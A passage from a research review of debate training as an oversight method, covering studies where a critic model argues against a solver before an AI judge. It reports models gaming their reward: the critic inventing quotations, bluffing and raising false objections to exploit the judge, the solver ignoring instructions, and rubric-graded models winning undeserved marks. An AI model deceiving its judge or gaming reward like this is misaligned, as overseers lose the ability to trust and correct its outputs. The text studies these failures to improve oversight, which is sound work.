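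Limiting the length of critiques kept the game balanced. But a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle mistake, so the judge may accept a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will usually lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Finding the right restrictions may be harder on tasks where developers can't measure accuracy.

Even with these limits, the critic wasn't honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm right answers, which it often did early in training but rarely did by the end, because objecting brought more reward. It pointed out real gaps in the solver's reasoning, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems. The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it eventually learned to ignore that instruction and reached about the same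 peak accuracy as usual. They describe this as a fairly mild test, since a model that had learned to mislead people might be harder to correct than one that was told to.

Another experiment used a weaker judge, with its hidden reasoning turned off and its verdicts limited to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff, often inventing quotations from the solver's answer. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, and the solver's accuracy nearly matched what it had achieved with the stronger judge and no reply. The solver's replies had faults too, including words in all capitals and accusations against the critic.

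Brown-Cohen and Kenton tolerate a dishonest critic because, after training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth. But the solver and critic are the same model, and the experiment didn't test whether a model that learns to bluff as a critic becomes less honest in other situations.

A critic may also know the truth and still fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the right answers, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or that its verdicts were too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. Irving and colleagues hope that lies are harder to tell than to refute, but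 that depends on the judge recognising a good refutation.

### Higher accuracy with a less reliable judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with false objections.

A judge that rejects most right answers can still help train the solver to give better ones. The third judge in the invented example accepts only 33% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones, so being right raises the solver's chance of winning by 21 percentage points. The judge fooled by the solver accepts 99% of right answers and 88% of wrong ones, so being right adds only 11 points. The two judges have similar Matthews correlations, but the one that rejects too much gives the solver a stronger incentive to be right. If the critic became so persuasive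 that the judge rejected everything, the solver would have nothing to learn from.

The two experiments also differed in setup. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could solve before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by limiting the length of its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' model still had a lot of room to improve at solving problems and criticising solutions. They also used more capable models and adjusted all of the models' weights.

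The two studies differ in so many ways that it's hard to know why one judge held up better than the other. Their results are closer than they first appear, because Kenton and colleagues' critic also exploited the judge until they limited the critic's output. Carro and colleagues review both studies and call debate training promising, but they say preventing exploitation of the judge is still an open challenge.

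### Questions without an answer key

These results may not apply to questions whose answers can't be checked. A judge can often recalculate a disputed sum, but if two systems disagree about whether a research plan is wise, the judge may have only their arguments to rely on.

The mathematics test may have been unusually hard in one respect, though, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. Even if the critic found a real flaw in the reasoning, the answer could still be right, so the judge might have to solve the problem itself. By contrast, a serious flaw in the reasoning of a safety report may be enough for a reviewer to reject it.

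Without a critic, reward hacking also occurs on open-ended questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, using an AI judge that marked each answer against a checklist. Three stronger AI models then reviewed the marks. When a weak judge marked the medical answers, the share of newly awarded marks that all three reviewers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

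A critic might help by pointing out when an answer only partly meets a requirement, a common reason for undeserved marks. But the checklist was also a problem. Even with the stronger judge, AI graders that used the checklist preferred the trained model, while graders that didn't use it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and concise. A critic that argued only about the checklist could miss the drop in accuracy and concision.

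Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on such tasks by using a more powerful AI judge as a substitute for the truth. But in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, strong judges reached opposite conclusions depending on how they were told to grade. The gap in ability between judge and solver could also matter. Kenton and colleagues used similar models for both, and a person supervising a far more capable system might make different kinds of mistakes.

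There's also a theoretical reason for caution. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that debaters may fail to learn a winning argument even when one exists. In the paper's model, the debaters have to work out the judge's standards from its verdicts.

Lechner and colleagues prove that a few wrong verdicts from the judge can cause many mistakes. For any number d greater than 1, there are problems that the debaters can learn after at most d mistakes if the judge is always right. But if the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes is at least on the order of d × k. With d = 20 and k = 50, that would be on the order of 1,000 mistakes. By contrast, when a system learns from ordinary labelled examples, its error rate can eventually fall to about the share of labels that are wrong. Lechner and colleagues also found problems that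 opposing debaters can't learn at all but cooperating ones can learn after a few mistakes.

These are worst cases, so they don't show that debate training will usually fail. There is also little practical evidence about the more elaborate forms of debate. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models for prover-estimator debate. The models learned almost nothing, but they were probably too small for a fair test.
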